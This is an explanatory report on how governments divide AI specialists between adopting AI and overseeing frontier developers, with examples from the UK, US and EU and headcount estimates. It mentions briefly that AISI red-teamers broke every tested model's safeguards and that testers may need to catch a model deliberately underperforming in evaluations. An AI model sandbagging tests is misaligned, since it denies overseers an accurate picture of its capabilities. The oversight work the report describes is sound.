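# Government demand for AI specialists: adopting AI versus overseeing frontier developers

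## Why governments hire AI specialists, and which bodies do it

Governments hire AI specialists to use AI within the state and to oversee the companies that make the most powerful models. The first group builds software for ministries, buys it from companies or runs it for the armed forces. The second examines the developers and tests their models for dangers to the public. Both groups, which may work in the same ministry, need to understand how large language models behave. These are the systems, trained on vast amounts of text, that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. An engineer building software for a ministry needs to know whether a model can do a particular job, while a tester needs to know what it could do in anyone's hands, including an attacker's.

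Adoption work means building, buying or running AI systems for a government's own use, in civilian services or in defence. Oversight work means examining frontier developers and their models on the public's behalf, whether or not the government uses those models. Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write, program, translate and answer scientific questions without separate training for each task. Assurance work, which lies between adoption and oversight, means checking that the AI systems a government itself uses are safe, lawful and reliable.

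Britain has a team of each main kind in one ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT.

### Sorting replies from the public

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, known as i.AI, builds AI tools for government departments. One of them, Consult, helps officials analyse replies to public consultations. When a British department plans a new rule, it often publishes the proposal and invites anyone to reply. Government runs about 500 of these consultations a year. The UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* estimates that the analysis takes officials about 75,000 days a year and costs £20 million in staff time.

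According to a record DSIT published in May 2025, Consult passes the replies to a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o in the version described) through a series of instructions. The first step adds background to the consultation question so that it makes sense on its own. The model then labels each reply as for or against the proposal. The software groups the replies by label, feeds them to the model in batches and collects a list of topics from each batch. Further instructions merge the lists, remove duplicates and strip out wording that takes a side. Finally, the model matches each reply to the topics that fit and gives a reason for its choice. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the topics might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".

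The i.AI engineers used an existing model without altering it. They wrote the instructions, split the text into batches, dealt with failed requests and checked that the answers came back in the right format. To compare the tool, Consult, with people, they had two policy advisers who had worked on a past consultation each sort 200 replies to each of three questions, and used a senior adviser's answers as the standard. Consult chose the same themes as the senior adviser 62% of the time. The two advisers did so 70 to 73% of the time, but they agreed with each other only 62% of the time, and they skipped or misplaced 29 of their 1,200 answers. With only three questions and one person's judgement as the standard, the comparison shows little more than that Consult sorts replies roughly as well as a competent official.

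Officials still make the decisions and can change any of Consult's themes. When the tool was first used live, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, they also read all of the roughly 2,000 replies. They left the tool's themes unchanged for 60% of replies, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* by the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI). In a much larger trial that followed, Consult grouped more than 50,000 replies to a review of the water industry into themes in around two hours, Horton (2025) reported in *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days*. i.AI plans a wider release in 2027.

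### Testing for help with weapons

The AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to the same department. It describes its task as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and its staff test leading models before and after companies release them. A researcher there might spend a month on whether a new model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so the staff measure the skills such a project would require.

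The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes how the institute tests AI models. Researchers first give models and people with doctorates two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. The human experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models passed the experts' biology score in early 2024 and their chemistry score later that year. The researchers also have models write full laboratory instructions, and have confirmed that some of these work in the lab. Specialists then try to break the safeguards that should stop a model from answering dangerous requests, and have succeeded with every system they tested.

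Uplift, or how much better people do with a model than without one, is the hardest thing to measure. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports an AISI result that non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write workable instructions for recreating a virus as non-experts who had only the internet. A randomised trial in the summer of 2025, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found much less uplift. Its 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together model the making of a virus, and 5.2% of those with a language model completed the whole sequence against 6.6% of those with the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results may differ partly because writing a good plan is easier than carrying it out. So few people finished in either group that the trial could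 also easily have missed a modest effect. Oversight researchers have to weigh results like these and tell ministers how worried to be.

Tests of this sort are dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause catastrophic harm. An evaluation is any structured test of a model, with set tasks, a way of scoring the answers and usually a human baseline. i.AI's comparison of Consult with two policy advisers was also an evaluation, but it was assurance work because it checked a tool that the government meant to use. i.AI lists evaluation among its engineers' specialisms, so the word "evaluation" in a job title does not show whether the job involves adopting AI or overseeing frontier developers. i.AI has published Consult's code for anyone to use, while AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tests in case someone misuses them.

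Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm, such as an AI-aided biological attack, a major cyberattack or a loss of human control over AI systems. European law uses a wider term, "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control as systemic risks, along with harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

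### The main bodies

| Side | Body | Start and changes of name | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), UK | 2023; part of the Government Digital Service since January 2025 | Builds AI tools for departments |
| Adoption | Government Digital Service (GDS), UK | 2011; present form since January 2025 | Acts as the digital centre of government |
| Adoption | General Services Administration (GSA), US | 1949 | Buys AI for federal agencies and runs a shared AI platform |
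| Adoption | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), US | December 2021; Super Intelligence Office since 13 November 2026 | Supplies the armed forces with data and AI systems |
| Adoption | Tech Force, US | 15 December 2025 | Places technologists in federal agencies for two-year terms |
| Oversight | AI Security Institute (AISI), UK | 2023; AI Safety Institute until February 2025 | Tests frontier models and researches safeguards |
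| Oversight | CAISSI, US | November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute; CAISI from June 2025; CAISSI since 2026 | Tests commercial models for risks to national security |
| Oversight | EU AI Office, AI Safety unit | 2024 | Identifies systemic risks from the most capable models |
| Oversight | EU AI Office, Regulation and Compliance unit | 2024 | Works on investigations and penalties under the AI Act |

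Several of these bodies were formed by mergers, so adding up their headcounts can count the same staff twice. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) joined three other bodies, including the older Government Digital Service, to form the new GDS in January 2025, so a headcount for GDS should already include i.AI. The Pentagon also created the CDAO by merger, combining the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service and several data programmes, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*.

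In the United States, adopting AI also involves a great deal of buying. GSA, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, negotiates government-wide prices under a scheme named OneGov. Washington Technology's *GSA introduces USAi.Gov to streamline AI adoption across government* (2025) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the scheme's suppliers. In September 2026 GSA announced a further agreement with OpenAI, which offers ChatGPT models at half price for 27 months. Frontier developers therefore supply one part of the government while another part examines their products. Some were also enlisted to help train government recruits. When the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human-resources agency, launched Tech Force, it named OpenAI, Meta and xAI among the private-sector partners that would do so.

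The American names have changed fastest. The US AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023 under President Biden, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the change as a turn away from regulation and towards American innovation. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" or "SI". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that for now the order applies the new term to the same technologies as the old one. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The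 CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), and ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that its programmes continue as before. An "SI engineer" in a Washington job advertisement is therefore an AI engineer, and a search of vacancies for "AI" alone will miss the post.

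The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, created its AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). The office has six units, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, and only two of them do oversight. When the Commission unveiled the office, EUbusiness reported that the Regulation and Compliance unit contributes to investigations and administers sanctions, while the AI Safety unit looks for systemic risks in very capable models. To judge by their names, the other four units, such as "AI in Health and Life Science", deal mostly with research and with the spread of AI through Europe's economy. Their staff neither examine frontier developers nor equip the Commission with AI for its own use.

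Oversight bodies also differ in what they can demand. AISI depends on companies' cooperation for early access to models, and the American centre works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The EU AI Office has had legal powers over the makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Some asked about safety, security and outside testing. Others, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training material. A lawyer working on the copyright requests is supervising AI developers but contributes little to controlling catastrophic risk.

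The split between adoption and oversight bodies is not strict. In 2026 GSA and the American centre, then still called CAISI, began joint work on ways to test AI systems before federal agencies use them. The centre is an oversight body, but this assurance work helps agencies adopt AI.

### Two questions about the split

How much a rise in government hiring would help with catastrophic risk depends on whether most of the new posts go to adoption and, if so, whether adoption staff could help oversee catastrophic risk without long retraining, for instance if a government reassigned them in an emergency. An i.AI engineer already knows how to call a model, score its answers and compare them with a person's. It is much less clear whether those skills carry over to judging a virology protocol or catching a model that deliberately underperforms in a test.

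A forecast of total hiring doesn't show why governments hire AI specialists or which bodies hire them. Suppose a government has 1,000 AI specialists, measured in full-time equivalents (FTE, where one FTE is a year of full-time work by one person or several part-timers), and 100 of them work in oversight. Forecasters correctly predict that the number of posts will double in three years. If the new posts follow the old proportions, the government will have 200 people in oversight. If every new post goes to adoption, it will still have 100. If the new adoption posts also draw 20 people away from oversight bodies and those bodies don't replace them, it will have 80. This last case is an example of crowding out, in which adoption hiring leaves oversight bodies with fewer or weaker staff than they would otherwise have had.

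Even if today's proportions were known, oversight's share of new posts could differ from its share of existing ones. Demand for adoption and oversight staff probably grows for different reasons. Nearly every department has letters to sort, forms to process and software to replace, so adoption can create work for engineers across government. Frontier models are few by comparison. AISI studied just over 30 advanced systems in its first two years. But the work on each model may well grow, since a test in which a model attacks a simulated computer network takes far more preparation than writing a list of questions.

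Even a single office can mix safety work with other work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* refers in its title to those who work on AI safety, so counting the whole office as Europe's safety staff would overstate the number more than threefold. Tech Force recruits are harder to classify. SiliconANGLE's *Trump is recruiting tech personnel for government Tech Force* (2025) reported plans for about 1,000 engineers and other specialists, and OPM described their purpose as modernising the federal government, which is adoption work. But OPM's list of participating agencies includes the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, so some recruits could end up testing frontier models, though the reported total doesn't show how many.

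## Deciding which government jobs count as oversight

An analyst has to sort posts by their duties, because the name of an employer or programme doesn't show what a recruit will do. Job adverts are the most detailed public record of those duties. The analyst can classify most posts by asking whose system the employee examines, for whom, and what can happen as a result of a finding.

| Class | Whose system? | For whom? | What can follow? |
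|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The employee's own product, or none | The department that will use the product | A better or cheaper product |
| Assurance | One that the government uses or may use | The department that relies on it | The department repairs, restricts or rejects it |
| Oversight | A developer's model, whether or not the government uses it | The public | The developer changes the model, or ministers or regulators act |

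Ownership of the system alone can't determine whether a job counts as oversight, because governments buy the same models that they examine. If a federal agency tests ChatGPT before giving it to staff, the work is assurance. The model belongs to OpenAI, but the agency is checking whether it suits the agency's own work, and can turn it down if the test goes badly. Testing the same model to see whether it would help someone plan a biological attack is oversight, even if no ministry ever uses ChatGPT, because the government is acting for everyone the attacker might harm.

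A government job can count as oversight even if its findings have no legal force, as long as they can lead a developer to strengthen a model's safeguards or ministers to act. Requiring legal powers would exclude the staff of AISI and the American centre, which both rely on companies' cooperation.

Many posts combine several kinds of work, and each is classed by the duty that takes up most of the employee's time. Adverts rarely show how that time is divided, so the analyst has to rely on the job's stated purpose and the first duties listed. If no duty clearly dominates, the post counts as half a post in each of the two main classes. Managers count if they make technical decisions, but secretaries don't, because the aim is to count specialists. Some government AI jobs, such as running research grants, fit none of the three classes and are left out of the total.

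### Sorting real adverts

Until 2 February 2026, US Tech Force was recruiting software engineers to lead projects for federal agencies. They would plan and build applications, deal with vendors, and use AI tools to write code and find defects. The job counts as adoption because it provides the agency with working software and doesn't involve examining anyone's model. Even adoption is a loose fit, since the engineers would use AI to build software rather than build AI. Leaving them out as ordinary programmers would lower the adoption total and raise oversight's share of the jobs counted.

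The engineer's job at i.AI is easier to classify. According to i.AI's *Applied AI Engineer*, recruits build products for the public sector on top of the latest models. They also evaluate models, and senior candidates must be able to identify the safety risks of using frontier models in sensitive settings. But the engineers measure accuracy, speed, cost and fairness to improve i.AI's own products, so the job counts as adoption.

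US Tech Force also sought cybersecurity specialists in the spring of 2026, and their possible duties included "technical oversight". In this advert the phrase refers to the security of the agencies' own computer systems, and OPM described the role as protecting federal systems. No listed duty involves a frontier developer, so the job isn't oversight. It would be assurance if the recruit ended up checking AI systems, but the listed duties don't mention any, so by default the post stays out of the count.

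Candidates for one defence post on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site, can qualify with a year's experience of planning and running tests on AI systems, including checks that a system meets its specification. The recruit must be able to obtain a top-secret clearance and meet the medical rules for travel to the military's combatant commands. These conditions suggest that the tester works for the forces that will use the systems, so the job is assurance. The Pentagon recruits whom US Tech Force calls "forward deployed engineers" mainly integrate and modernise software, which is adoption. They may also work with automated tests, but those tests check new software as engineers write it.

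AISI advertised for two technical programme managers in the summer of 2026. Neither would mainly run tests, but both jobs count as oversight because the models belong to outside developers and the results inform national policy. The manager in AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio* helps researchers turn loose questions into projects and recommends which technical work to start or stop. The team measures what AI models can do in chemistry and biology so that the government has an accurate view of the risks. The manager also works with the Ministry of Defence on research into those risks, not on the ministry's own AI. The manager in AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* has similar duties in a team that tests frontier models before release and has evaluated Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

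The American centre, then still named CAISI, wanted an evaluator for biological AI. It said the recruit would design and run national-security tests of models that, for example, predict or design biological molecules. A university or a biotechnology firm may have made such a model, so the strict definition of oversight, which covers frontier developers, could exclude the job. Including it makes more sense, because the evaluator examines other people's models for dangers to the public, and because AISI's chemical and biological team also tests specialised models alongside general ones.

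European Commission jobs that apply the AI Act count as oversight if the work can lead to enforcement against a company. Technology specialists at the EU AI Office will evaluate general-purpose models for systemic risks and join teams that investigate breaches of the Act, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). The office can order a company to correct a breach and can fine it, so the job is plainly oversight. The Commission's IT department also hires people to apply the Act, including one recruit who was to lead a team that helps ensure the Commission's own AI tools comply with it (European Commission, 2026). That job is assurance, although the employer and the law are the same.

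Two other posts at the American centre, CAISI, are harder to classify. One was for a technical specialist on its Frontier Assessment team, who would evaluate American and foreign models, follow international competition and track the spread of AI. The post counts as oversight because evaluation is the first duty listed and the job also includes helping to assess cyber, biological and chemical risks. It might be fairer to count it as half a post in an estimate of staff working on catastrophic risk. The other was for a research scientist to study how AI performs in real use at businesses, federal agencies and other organisations. The work on agencies is assurance, but the work on businesses fits none of the classes because the scientist would examine neither a developer nor the government's own tools.

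### Narrow and broad counts

In a hypothetical sample of 100 government AI posts, 80 are in adoption, 12 in assurance and 8 in oversight. A narrow count of only the oversight posts gives an oversight share of 8%, while a broad count that adds the assurance posts gives 20%. Two analysts who classify every post the same way could therefore publish shares that differ by a factor of 2.5.

The narrow count suits questions about frontier developers, such as whether a government has enough people to examine several new models at once. The broad count shows what share of its AI workforce a government assigns to checking systems rather than building them. It also gives a rough idea of how many people already test AI for a living and might, with some retraining, help the oversight bodies in an emergency. Using the broad count to judge readiness for catastrophic risk would make the government look far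 better prepared than it is.

The broad and narrow shares can also move in opposite directions. If the government in the example hires 12 more assurance staff and nobody else, it has 112 posts. The broad share rises from 20% to 29%, while the narrow share falls from 8% to 7%. A minister could truthfully announce that the number of people checking AI had grown by more than half, although nobody new was examining frontier developers.

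The oversight class is so small that a few sorting mistakes can distort it badly. If an analyst wrongly puts four of the assurance posts in oversight, the narrow share rises from 8% to 12%, while the broad share doesn't change. Mixed posts cause the same problem on a smaller scale. A careful estimate therefore gives both counts as ranges, leaving out the doubtful posts at the low end and including them at the high end.

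### Common errors

The quickest way to count oversight jobs is to include everyone who works for a body with a suitable name. A figure that exactly matches the body's total headcount usually means this method was used. At the EU AI Office, it gives far too high a figure because not all staff are inspectors. One vacancy, for example, was for a policy officer in the "AI for Societal Good" unit, which the European Commission (2025) listed under science and research. Counting only the AI Safety unit gives too low a figure because the Regulation and Compliance unit also investigates developers.

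Keyword searches return some jobs that aren't oversight and miss others that are. Searching full adverts for "AI safety" picks up an administrative agent in the AI Safety unit, a post the European Commission (2025) lists under operational, administrative and secretarial assistance. Searching for "evaluation" picks up the post in *AI Evaluation Engineer (i.AI)* (2025). That engineer tests i.AI's own tools for accuracy and bias and learns red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, so the job is assurance rather than oversight. Searching job titles for "AI safety" misses "Technology Specialist" and "Technical Programme Manager", although both kinds of post are oversight.

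Counts of government employees leave out people who do the same work for a contractor. American Systems, a US company, advertised for someone to help write the Pentagon's policies on testing, including the testing of AI. This is assurance work, but whoever does it won't be on the government's payroll. The Pentagon also sought proposals for software that connects to AI models, runs them through tests and scores the results, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*. In December 2025 CAISI, an oversight body, invited experts to join as guest researchers or through non-profit organisations, as well as in federal jobs.

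A body that publishes far more than its payroll could produce is probably relying on outside staff. Leaving them out doesn't always understate oversight's share, because adoption teams use contractors too. The share is comparable only if the analyst counts outside staff in all three classes, ideally as full-time equivalents, or in none of them.

Advertised posts are a poor guide to filled ones, partly because one advert can cover several jobs. The Justice AI Unit, in Britain's Ministry of Justice, offered five posts in one advert in September 2026 and planned to keep a reserve list of candidates for 12 months. i.AI advertised "multiple roles" for engineers without giving a number. Tech Force uses a single announcement for many agencies and passes them a list of qualified candidates, who have no guarantee of a job. Counting each announcement as one post would therefore understate the number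 of recruits, and counting everyone on the list would overstate it.

Some advertised posts stay empty for months. In late 2024 the AI Office began recruiting a lead scientific adviser to focus on testing general-purpose models, and the following May an official there told Euronews (2025) that the process was still under way. Hiring plans for whole offices slip too. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff and meant to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. That would have brought it to about 160 if nobody left. In 2026 Agence Europe reported the Commission's figure as "more than 140". Both headcounts are imprecise, so the shortfall may be smaller than it looks, but adding the planned posts to the 2025 headcount would probably have given too high a total.

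The AI Office expects to offer roughly 40 enforcement jobs in 2027, but they depend on the budget, and the European Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment. The jobs are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technology specialists, so filling all of them would add fewer than 40 people who can test a model.

Counting adverts can also produce a figure that is far too low. On 30 September 2026 the careers page of CAISI, the American centre, described six teams, including one for cyber and one for chemistry and biology, but none was hiring. A count of vacancies that day would have put the centre's need for oversight staff at zero, when the page showed only that it wasn't recruiting.

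## Counting both sides in the United States

In mid-November 2026, US Tech Force had about 500 engineers working in federal agencies, while CAISSI, the federal centre that tests frontier models, probably had between 22 and 43 staff. The Tech Force figure comes from the head of the agency that runs the programme. CAISSI doesn't publish its headcount, so the range is an estimate based on its budget. The Tech Force figure also leaves out some people who help the government adopt AI, and the CAISSI figure leaves out some who work on overseeing frontier developers.

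### Tech Force's first year

When OPM launched Tech Force in December 2025, it aimed to hire 1,000 people by the end of March, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative*. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, expected most to start at two of the upper grades of the federal pay scale, with salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000.

Hiring took much longer than planned. OPM began offering candidates to agencies around April, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). By May it had hired roughly 200 people, but only 10 had started work. About 60 were at work in June. On 17 November, more than seven months after the deadline, Kupor told a conference that "just about 500 engineers" were working for agencies, half the target. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) gave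 the same number on the same day, but both reports probably rest on Kupor's remarks, so the second adds little confirmation.

The comparison with CAISI depends heavily on which of these figures an analyst picks. The multiples below assume that CAISI had 22 to 43 staff all year.

| Point in 2026 | Tech Force | Multiple of CAISSI's estimated staff |
|---|---|---|
| End of March | 1,000 hires planned | 23 to 45 |
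| May | 200 hired | 5 to 9 |
| May | 10 at work | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| June | 60 at work | 1.4 to 2.7 |
| Mid-November | 500 at work | 12 to 23 |

In May the testing centre probably had more people working than Tech Force did, although Tech Force's launch target was more than 20 times the centre's size.

The November headcount also overstates how much work Tech Force did in 2026. If its headcount rose steadily from 60 in mid-June to 500 in mid-November and then held level until the end of December, the recruits would have supplied about 180 FTE for the year, four to eight times CAISSI's staff. In 2027 the same 500 people would supply 500 FTE if none left.

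Some of the 500 probably shouldn't be counted as adoption staff, notably the cybersecurity specialists and any recruits who test models at the Commerce Department. Kupor called them all engineers, so his description doesn't show how many do each kind of work. If only half do adoption work, Tech Force has 250 adoption staff, 6 to 11 times CAISI's staff.

At the salaries Kupor announced, 500 recruits cost between $65 million and $98 million a year before pensions, offices and equipment. Congress gives CAISI about $10 million a year to cover all its expenses.

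### Adoption outside Tech Force

Tech Force is only the newest part of the adoption side. A full count would add the AI buyers at the General Services Administration, the staff of the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office, the people in the armed forces who run AI systems, and the teams that departments have set up for themselves. ExecutiveGov (2026) reported, for example, that the Department of Veterans Affairs planned an "AI Corps" of 10 experts to lead model design, data science and AI training for staff.

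Adding these groups to the Tech Force total could count some people twice, because OPM said Tech Force would staff projects at agencies including GSA and the Pentagon.

Federal agencies have to list their AI use cases every year, each being one application of AI to one task. The inventory published in April 2026 had 3,611 entries, more than double the year before, according to ExecutiveGov. The inventory is an imperfect substitute for the missing headcounts because entries differ enormously in how much work they need. At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, one entry can be a tool that summarises meetings in Microsoft Teams and another a system that chooses tax returns for audit. The meeting tool needs hardly any specialists because the IRS bought it as a finished product.

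The IRS list shows other problems. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the list grew from 10 use cases in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. Part of the growth came from late reporting, since the IRS had started 43 of the projects before August 2022 but didn't add them to its internal list until 2023 or later. In June 2025, 77 of the 126 were still in development, and about 80% involved some contracting, so many of the people doing the work may not have been civil servants. The public list also leaves out many projects, because agencies may withhold sensitive ones and some research. In December 2024 the IRS published 49 use cases and had 107 on its internal list.

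Money is hard to turn into staff too. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal agencies' technology projects, announced four awards worth about $83.4 million at the end of September 2026. Will (2026), in *New TMF investments*, described what each one buys:

| Department | Award | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| State | $17.3 million | AI agents for the help desk, research and scenario planning |
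| Agriculture | $10 million | One platform in place of ten environmental-review systems, with AI to find applications eligible for the fastest review |
| Agriculture | $52.3 million | A new payroll system built around AI and automation |
| Transportation | $3.8 million | AI to sort airline complaints and spot duplicates |

AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The State Department had already received $18.2 million from the fund to put generative AI on its networks. The payroll award mostly pays to replace an old and risky system, and excluding it reduces the four awards' total to $31.1 million.

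Agencies will use commercial products for these projects, so much of the money will presumably go to suppliers, and dividing it by the cost of a government engineer would produce a meaningless headcount. The error would be worse with large contracts. In July 2026, Veterans Affairs gave the software company Salesforce a contract worth up to $1.6 billion to bring AI into the department's work, according to ExecutiveGov. Dividing that maximum by $350,000 per engineer would imply more than 4,500 government engineers, even though the contract pays a private company.

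Budgets can still give a rough idea of scale. According to GAO, the IRS's Research, Applied Analytics and Statistics unit estimated that it spent over $28 million on AI in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025) and would spend $32 million in fiscal year 2026. These sums cover contractors, software and hardware but leave out some staff costs. Even without those costs, the 2026 estimate is about three times what Congress gave CAISSI.

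### Setting departures against hires

Hiring figures leave out departures. More than 300,000 people left the federal government in 2025, according to Federal News Network, but that total covers every occupation. Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the Trump administration pushed out nearly 20,000 technology, data and telecommunications staff that year. That is about 40 departures for each Tech Force recruit at work in November 2026. Most of the 20,000 were probably not AI specialists, so the figure can't be subtracted from the adoption total.

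The clearest evidence on AI staff comes from the IRS. GAO found that between January and May 2025, the agency's research unit lost 63 people who had worked on AI, about a tenth of the unit's staff. Some had worked on AI only part time, so the loss was smaller than 63 full-time equivalents. Still, Tech Force took until June 2026 to put about 60 people to work across the entire government.

Other IRS teams lost a larger share of their people. The chief technology officer's AI team, which built trial projects such as tools for writing code, had lost half its staff by May 2025. The officer paused or suspended support for 10 of the team's 11 projects. The team that governs the agency's use of AI lost more than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors. Its members help project teams meet federal rules and keep the inventory up to date, which is mostly assurance work. A net count for the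 IRS would therefore show fewer adoption and assurance staff.

The IRS later rehired some of the people it had dismissed, but officials told GAO that the agency had moved many of them to other work, so not all of them returned to AI. The IRS was also under a hiring freeze, and agencies across the government could hire only one person for every four who left.

These dismissals also make it harder to tell where earlier recruits went. Under President Biden, agencies hired AI specialists in a campaign known as the "AI talent surge", which ran from 2023 until early 2025. An analyst would need to know which agencies hired them and how many stayed. New federal employees have weak job protection during a probationary period, and the Trump administration targeted them early in its cuts, according to Government Executive. The IRS fired generative-AI experts who were still on probation. People hired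 late in the surge would have faced the same risk, so adding the surge's hires to today's adoption total would probably overstate it.

The number of federal AI use cases more than doubled in 2025, while nearly 20,000 technologists left. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, quoted Rudolf Rojas, an Agriculture Department official, who said the department no longer had the resources for a person to supervise its AI tools. He wanted the tools to do the work and report back, with tight limits on what they could access. If other departments do the same, use cases could multiply again without many new specialists.

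### Estimating CAISSI's staff from its budget

CAISI calls its six teams small but gives no headcounts. In fiscal 2026 Congress gave NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, $55 million for AI, including $10 million for the centre, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). NIST slides (2026) put the centre's base budget at $11 million. The centre also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Adding half the loan brings the centre's annual total to about $15 million. The fund's four awards of September 2026 totalled eight times the amount of that loan.

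To turn this money into people, an analyst needs the cost of employing one of them. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, worked one out while estimating what the centre would need to carry out its duties. The calculation has three steps:

1. IFP took a salary of $195,200, the top of the highest ordinary federal grade in Washington, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover the agency's other internal costs. NIST's own accounts supplied the multiplier. The result is about $350,000 per person.
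2. It added 10% for further overheads, which brings the cost to $385,000.
3. It then allowed another 10% of that sum for contracts and grants and 8% for computing power. Each post now costs about $454,000.

The lower price fits a centre that spends nearly all its money on staff, and the higher price fits one that also pays for outside experts and computing time.

| Annual money | Staff at $350,000 each | Staff at $454,000 each |
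|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 29 | 22 |
| $11 million | 31 | 24 |
| $15 million | 43 | 33 |

The range of 22 to 43 people comes from the corner cells of this table. That is about four to seven people for each of the six teams, which fits the description "small".

By late 2026 the lower half of the range looked more likely. The loan covered a period that ended on 30 September, so unless the centre still had some of the money, it was back to roughly $10 million a year. That budget lowers the estimate to between 22 and 29. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that people had also left, and the centre had no permanent director.

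IFP's assumptions could err in either direction. It applied one salary to everyone, which would overstate the cost of administrators and junior scientists and understate that of senior researchers. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is a useful comparison because its budget is of a similar size. The House Science Committee (2026) put the office's funding at $8 million in both fiscal 2025 and 2026, while its staff rose from 24 FTE to an estimated 33. The cost per FTE therefore fell from about $333,000 to $242,000. At the lower rate, $15 million would pay for about 62 people at CAISSI.

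A policy office presumably needs little computing power and doesn't compete with AI companies for staff as CAISI does, so $242,000 is probably too low for the centre. But the comparison shows that the centre could have more than 43 staff. Even if it had 62, Tech Force would still be eight times as large.

Only some of the people on the centre's payroll examine frontier developers. IFP assumed one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, so a payroll of 22 to 43 would include about 19 to 39 specialists. Some of those specialists do other work. The Applied Systems team measures, among other things, how much AI raises people's productivity, and the Partnerships team writes guidelines for companies and agencies and manages agreements with outside bodies. If all six teams were the same size, leaving out those two would cut the count by a third.

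Counting outside researchers would raise the figure again, since a budget estimate leaves out anyone paid from elsewhere. The Applied Systems team, for example, takes part in a fellowship scheme run through the National Academies, the scientific bodies that advise the federal government.

### Oversight outside CAISSI

The largest gap in the oversight count comes from President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which divided new duties among several agencies. The main ones are the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects classified networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian systems. Under the rules used to classify job adverts, these duties fall into different classes.

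| Body | Duty | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury, NSA and CISA | Develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities | Oversight |
| NSA director | Decide which models are advanced enough to be "covered frontier models" | Oversight |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA | Design a voluntary scheme for early government access to those models | Oversight |
| NIST and White House advisers | Consult on the tests and the scheme | Oversight, in a supporting role |
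| Treasury, with NSA and CISA | Coordinate the search for flaws in software and the release of repairs | None |
| CISA | Strengthen the defence of civilian agencies and expand AI tools for it | Adoption where staff supply AI tools, otherwise none |
| OPM | Expand Tech Force's recruitment of cybersecurity specialists | Not oversight; the class depends on the recruits' duties |

Under the voluntary scheme, a company could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Government staff who test the model in that time are doing oversight work, even if the results stay secret.

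Trump's order sets no staff numbers or budget for this work, and all of it is subject to available funds. Its only hiring instruction concerns Tech Force. The agencies may therefore have given the new tests to existing cyber specialists, who would not appear in CAISSI's budget or in a search for AI vacancies.

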